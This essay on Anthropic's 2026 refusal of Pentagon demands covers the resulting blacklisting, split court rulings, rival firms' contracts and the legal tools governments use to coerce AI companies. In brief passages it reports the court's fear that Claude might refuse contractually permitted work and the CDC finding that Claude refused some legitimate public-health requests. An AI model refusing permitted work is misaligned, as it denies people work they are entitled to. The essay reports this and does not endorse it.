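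Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and gave him until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If Anthropic refused, Hegseth would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers who might sabotage military systems. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to force the company to supply Claude without the limits. Amodei pointed out that the first threat treated Claude as a danger to national security and the second treated it as essential. On 26 February he announced that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree.

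More than an hour before the deadline, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth then announced the designation and said that no military contractor could do "any commercial activity" with the company. The ban on contractors was potentially the most damaging threat, because Amazon and Google both sell to the military and supply much of Anthropic's computing power. Anthropic's *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* argued that he had no legal authority to impose such a ban.

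Hegseth's formal letter, which Anthropic received on 4 March, was much narrower, covering only work on national security systems. That morning Emil Michael, the under secretary negotiating for the Pentagon, had emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

### Amodei's part and the board's

Amodei handled the negotiation himself. He exchanged emails and draft contract language with Michael from early December to early March, attended the meeting with Hegseth alongside Anthropic's head of policy, Sarah Heck, and issued the refusal in his own name. Neither the court's statement of facts nor Amodei's public statements mention any decision by the board or the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT). The directors presumably discussed a dispute that could cost the company billions of dollars, but they have no documented role in it.

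Amodei refused before he and his co-founders had the voting majority they have now, which comes from a special share Anthropic issued when it listed in November. The company's structure may still have helped. A chief executive who expects the board's support can take a harder line, and Anthropic's public benefit charter would have made it difficult for shareholders to sue over the lost business.

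Depending on one leader also had a drawback. On the day of the ban, Amodei wrote an angry memo to staff that dismissed the safety terms in OpenAI's new Pentagon contract as "safety theater". After it leaked, he apologised for its tone in *Where things stand with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026). Government lawyers later cited the memo as a reason not to trust the company, though it did not cause the designation, which Hegseth had completed before the leak.

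### Two courts disagree

Hegseth had used two laws, and Anthropic had to challenge his use of each in a different court. Lawfare found only one earlier publicly reported use of either law, in September 2025.

| | Federal court in San Francisco | Federal appeals court in Washington |
|---|---|---|
| What Anthropic challenged | The government-wide ban, the contractor boycott and a designation under a defence procurement law | A second designation, under a 2018 law on supply-chain security |
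| First ruling | 26 March: Judge Rita Lin suspends the measures | 8 April: the judges decline to suspend the designation |
| Main ruling | 27 August: Lin rules for Anthropic on most of its claims | 25 September: the judges rule for the Pentagon, 2–1 |
| Practical effect | Other agencies and contractors may deal with Anthropic | The Pentagon may keep Claude out of its systems and its contractors' defence work |

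Lin ruled that the government had illegally punished Anthropic for criticising it in public. She also found that the company did not fit the procurement law's definition of a supply-chain risk, which refers to sabotage by "an adversary". Nobody disputed that Anthropic could not access, change or shut down a model once the military had installed it.

The 2018 law covers manipulation by "any person", which makes it easier to apply to an American company. Huamani's *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026) reports that Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority in Washington that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" Anthropic might design Claude to refuse work that its contract allowed. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) adds that the majority rejected the company's claim of retaliation. Judge Karen Henderson dissented.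 At the hearing in May, she had called the Pentagon's actions "spectacular overreach" (Whitford, 2026).

The two rulings let Anthropic sell to most of the government but not to the Pentagon. On 13 October, the company asked all the judges of the Washington appeals court to rehear the case (Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). It argued that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). In late November, Morse thought the court would probably agree to rehear the case because it had reversed similar rulings three times since 2018 (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

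Anthropic has therefore kept its two limits, but they no longer apply to any Pentagon work. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reported in September that the migration to other companies' models was nearly complete.

Anthropic could afford to lose the contract, which was worth at most $200 million, only slightly more than the company took in each day in the third quarter of 2026. The wider measures could have done far more harm. More than 100 business customers told the company they were worried about the designation, and Anthropic told Lin that the full set of measures could reduce its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. Lin's injunction blocked most of the measures within a month, so we don't know whether Amodei, the board or the investors would have held out if the boycott had cut off the company's chips.

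### What OpenAI, Google and xAI accepted

In the summer of 2025, the Pentagon signed agreements worth up to $200 million each with OpenAI, Google and xAI, the same maximum as Anthropic's. All three later accepted terms that Anthropic had refused, though their terms were not identical.

xAI accepted first. Press reports in February 2026 said it had agreed to let the military use Grok on classified systems for any lawful purpose. OpenAI announced its own deal on the evening of 27 February, hours after Trump's ban. It said that the contract ruled out mass domestic surveillance and the use of its models to direct autonomous weapons. But the wording it published allowed "all lawful purposes", and limited autonomous weapons only where law or Pentagon policy already required human control. After heavy criticism, Altman admitted that the deal had looked "opportunistic and sloppy". Within days the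 two sides added a sentence against intentional domestic surveillance of Americans.

Google followed in April, according to The Information. Under its contract, Google's models were reportedly "not intended" for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but Google had no right to veto lawful operations. Hundreds of employees had urged Sundar Pichai to refuse classified work. Google had removed its pledge on weapons a year earlier.

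| Company | Leader | Who had ultimate control in early 2026 | Response to the "lawful use" demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Dario Amodei | A board whose majority the LTBT could elect | Refused to drop two limits |
| OpenAI | Sam Altman | The OpenAI Foundation | Accepted, with limits tied largely to existing law and policy |
| Google | Sundar Pichai | Larry Page and Sergey Brin, if they voted together | Reportedly accepted, with a statement of intent but no veto |
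| xAI | Elon Musk | Musk | Reportedly accepted |

This is the closest anyone has come to seeing different leaders and structures respond to the same demand. It counts against the simple theories that mission guardians or founder voting control lead a company to refuse. Anthropic refused and OpenAI signed, though both had mission guardians. Musk had enough votes to refuse regardless of other shareholders, as did Page and Brin together, but their companies accepted, while Anthropic refused without founder voting control. The view that leaders matter most fits this pattern better than either theory does.

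It doesn't prove that view, because each company has only one leader, which makes it hard to separate the leader's influence from the company's. If Altman had run Anthropic, its staff might have revolted over the terms he accepted at OpenAI. If Amodei had run Google, he might have found it harder to turn down the Pentagon, because Google has large government cloud contracts. Anthropic also presents itself to customers and recruits as the careful company, so giving in would have hurt it more than it hurt xAI.

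The companies also faced different pressures. Anthropic was defending limits in a contract it already had, while OpenAI was negotiating just as the Pentagon was losing a supplier. That timing may have helped OpenAI get better wording. Google decided after seeing what had happened to Anthropic.

Comparing two of Anthropic's own decisions avoids some of these problems. In the same month that it refused the Pentagon, it dropped its general promise to pause development of dangerous models. Its leader and structure were the same in both cases, so the outcomes probably differed because the promises did. Refusing to allow one customer two uses of its models did not slow Anthropic's research or help a rival build a better model, while pausing could have done both. Limits on customers may be much easier to keep than limits on development, even when the customer is the Pentagon.

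Anthropic's refusal also did little to prevent the two uses of AI. By June the Pentagon was testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026). The refusal may have influenced the terms, though, since OpenAI would have faced less pressure to add its sentence on surveillance if Anthropic had quietly agreed. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a court brief supporting Anthropic.

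Whatever wording a company negotiates, it also needs to know whether the military follows it. Anthropic's limits were only contractual. It could not see the military's prompts or technically enforce its policy. OpenAI said its models would run only in the cloud, with its own safety systems and security-cleared staff involved. OpenAI accepted weaker wording, but if these safeguards work as described, it may have a better chance than Anthropic of noticing a breach.

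### What each legal tool can do

A government that wants a company to drop a safeguard has several tools, and company structure offers little direct protection against any of them.

| Tool | What the government can do | Can a charter, trust or founder vote resist it? |
|---|---|---|
| Procurement exclusion | Stop buying from a company and keep its products out of contractors' government work | It can't stop the exclusion, but it can help leaders accept the lost revenue |
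| Defense Production Act | Make a company accept government orders and fill them first | No, if the order is valid; the company can challenge it in court |
| Export controls | Require a licence before a company shares technology abroad | No |
| Secret orders | Demand data or technical help and forbid the company to disclose it | No; trustees and shareholders may never learn of the order |

A charter cannot override a valid legal order. Under Delaware law, directors who knowingly make a company break the law violate their duty to it, whatever its stated purpose. If Anthropic's trust told the company's directors to defy such an order, it would be asking them to violate that duty. A governance structure can still support a chief executive who goes to court or gives up a contract, by protecting that person from dismissal and the board from angry shareholders. Trustees could also replace a chief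 executive who gave in too easily.

The Defense Production Act dates from the Korean War, and presidents have mostly used it to obtain goods that companies already make. Courts have not decided whether the Act could force an AI company to supply a model without its usual limits, or to train a new one. The government's regulations let a supplier reject an order if the buyer won't accept the supplier's regular terms of sale. Anthropic could argue that its usage policy is one of those terms. The government could reply that limits on use are not terms of sale, or it could rewrite the regulation. Executives who refused an order would risk up to a year in prison if they were found to have wilfully disobeyed the Act.

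Export controls may be more dangerous to a company because they are harder to challenge. The Commerce Department can send a private letter to one company requiring a licence for certain exports, as it did with the chipmaker Nvidia in 2022. Sharing controlled technology with a foreign employee inside the United States can also count as an export. A frontier AI company with customers and researchers from many countries would struggle to operate if officials controlled its models this way and then delayed its licences.

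Congress has also exempted export-control decisions from most of the ordinary rules on judicial review. Anthropic would therefore find it much harder to make some of the arguments that succeeded in San Francisco, such as that Hegseth's decision was arbitrary, but it could still claim that the government had violated its constitutional rights.

Secret government orders can keep oversight bodies from acting, because a legal ban on disclosure may stop them from finding out about a demand. The chief executive and a few lawyers would then have to decide alone whether to resist. The leader's character would matter a great deal, even though their legal options would be narrow.

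### Yahoo in 2008 and Apple in 2016

In 2007 the government secretly ordered Yahoo to hand over the communications of foreign intelligence targets without individual warrants, under a law Congress had passed that year. Yahoo resisted, arguing that the order was unconstitutional. A secret surveillance court ruled against it in April 2008, and the government then asked for a fine of $250,000 a day that would double every week. At that rate the fines would have totaled about $7.2 billion after 12 weeks, roughly Yahoo's revenue for the year.

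Yahoo gave in, and a secret appeals court upheld the order that August. The public did not learn that the company was Yahoo until 2013. Its co-founder Jerry Yang was chief executive throughout the court fight, which delayed the government by months but did not stop it.

Apple had more success in public. In February 2016 a judge ordered it to write software that would help the FBI unlock an iPhone belonging to one of the attackers who killed 14 people in San Bernardino, California. The government relied on the All Writs Act, a general law from 1789. Chief executive Tim Cook refused in an open letter, arguing that the same software could be used to break into other phones. Two weeks later, a judge in New York rejected a similar request in a drugs case. In March, the day before a hearing in the San Bernardino case, the FBI said that an outside party had offered a way into the phone. The government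 soon dropped the case, so no higher court decided whether Apple had to comply.

Apple had no controlling founder, mission guardian or public benefit charter, but it had three advantages over Yahoo. It could argue in public, the law behind the order was vague, and the FBI had another way to get what it wanted. Anthropic had similar advantages in 2026. The Pentagon could turn to other suppliers, so it had less need to force Anthropic to comply. If only one company had a model the military badly wanted, officials would have more reason to use the Defense Production Act instead of letting the company refuse.

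A company can sometimes withdraw a product instead of weakening it. In early 2025 the British government reportedly secretly ordered Apple to provide access to encrypted backups. Apple stopped offering the strongest encryption to new users in Britain and said existing users would have to turn it off. Customers there lost the protection, but Apple did not have to build a way around it for everyone else. An AI company might likewise close a service that a government wanted to misuse, though this would help little if the government already had a copy of the model.

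### The case for letting governments decide

Hegseth's posts contained insults, but his objection to "unelected tech executives" determining what the armed forces do deserves an answer. Voters can remove a president but not Dario Amodei, and most of Anthropic's shareholders can't remove him either. A country whose military has to ask a company's permission has handed part of its defence to someone it did not choose.

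An officer might also reasonably worry about needing a company's approval in the middle of an attack. Michael said that Anthropic's leaders had proposed in December 2025 that the Pentagon call them in real time if it needed an exception to one of the limits, though Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in military operations beyond its usage policies. The majority in Washington took the concern seriously, citing the danger that a heavily restricted model might stop working during an operation.

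Some people admire Amodei's refusal, but a right to refuse military uses can't belong only to founders with good judgement, so what other founders might do with the same power also matters. In 2022 Musk refused a Ukrainian request to extend SpaceX's Starlink internet service to Crimea for an attack on Russian ships, saying he did not want SpaceX to be complicit in a major escalation of the war. Some people thought the decision wise and others outrageous, but he made it as a private citizen with no duty to Ukrainian or American voters.

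But the democratic argument doesn't justify everything the government did. Amodei accepted that the military makes military decisions and offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. Lin also left the Pentagon free to stop using Claude. Elected officials have full control over their own operations if they can switch suppliers. Trying to stop the former supplier from trading with much of the economy punishes it for refusing, and could frighten the next company into keeping quiet about a real defect in its model.

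"All lawful uses" also gives more power to officials than to voters. Government lawyers would usually be the first to decide what is lawful, often in secret, and the Pentagon can rewrite its own policies on autonomous weapons. If Congress publicly debated and passed a law setting rules for military AI, it would have a much better claim to override a company's limits than a cabinet secretary imposing a three-day deadline.

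### When government pressure improves safety

Governments can also force a company to be more careful. California's safety law and the state's lawsuit against OpenAI both put legal pressure on companies whose leaders might prefer to be left alone. One useful way to tell whether a government demand supports safety is to ask whether a company could meet it by adding protections. A company could meet a requirement for stronger security that way, but Anthropic could satisfy the Pentagon only by removing limits.

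The test does not settle every case, because some safeguards are badly designed. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention found that the commercial version of Claude refused some of the agency's requests. Anthropic worked with the agency to let it use the model for its public health work. Removing those refusals for a qualified user was probably sensible, and not every government request for fewer restrictions should be treated as coercion.

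How the government makes a demand also matters. A safety law usually applies to every company above a certain size and lets them see the rules in advance, while the measures against Anthropic applied to one company that had argued with officials in public. A general law can still be bad, but officials can't use it as easily to settle a grudge.

A founder or trust that could defy the Pentagon over surveillance could also defy a regulator who had good reason to halt a dangerous model. It would be safer to put protection against coercion in the law that gives the government its powers. Without that protection, officials acting under the legislation Amodei proposed in November, for example, might hold up a safe model until its developer agreed to an unrelated demand, such as a military contract.

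Congress could reduce that danger by letting officials block a model only for specified safety reasons, setting a deadline for the decision, and giving the company a quick appeal. It should also require officials to explain their decisions in writing. The procurement law that Hegseth used had this requirement, and the four-page memo that made up the government's entire written case against Anthropic helped Lin judge his decision.
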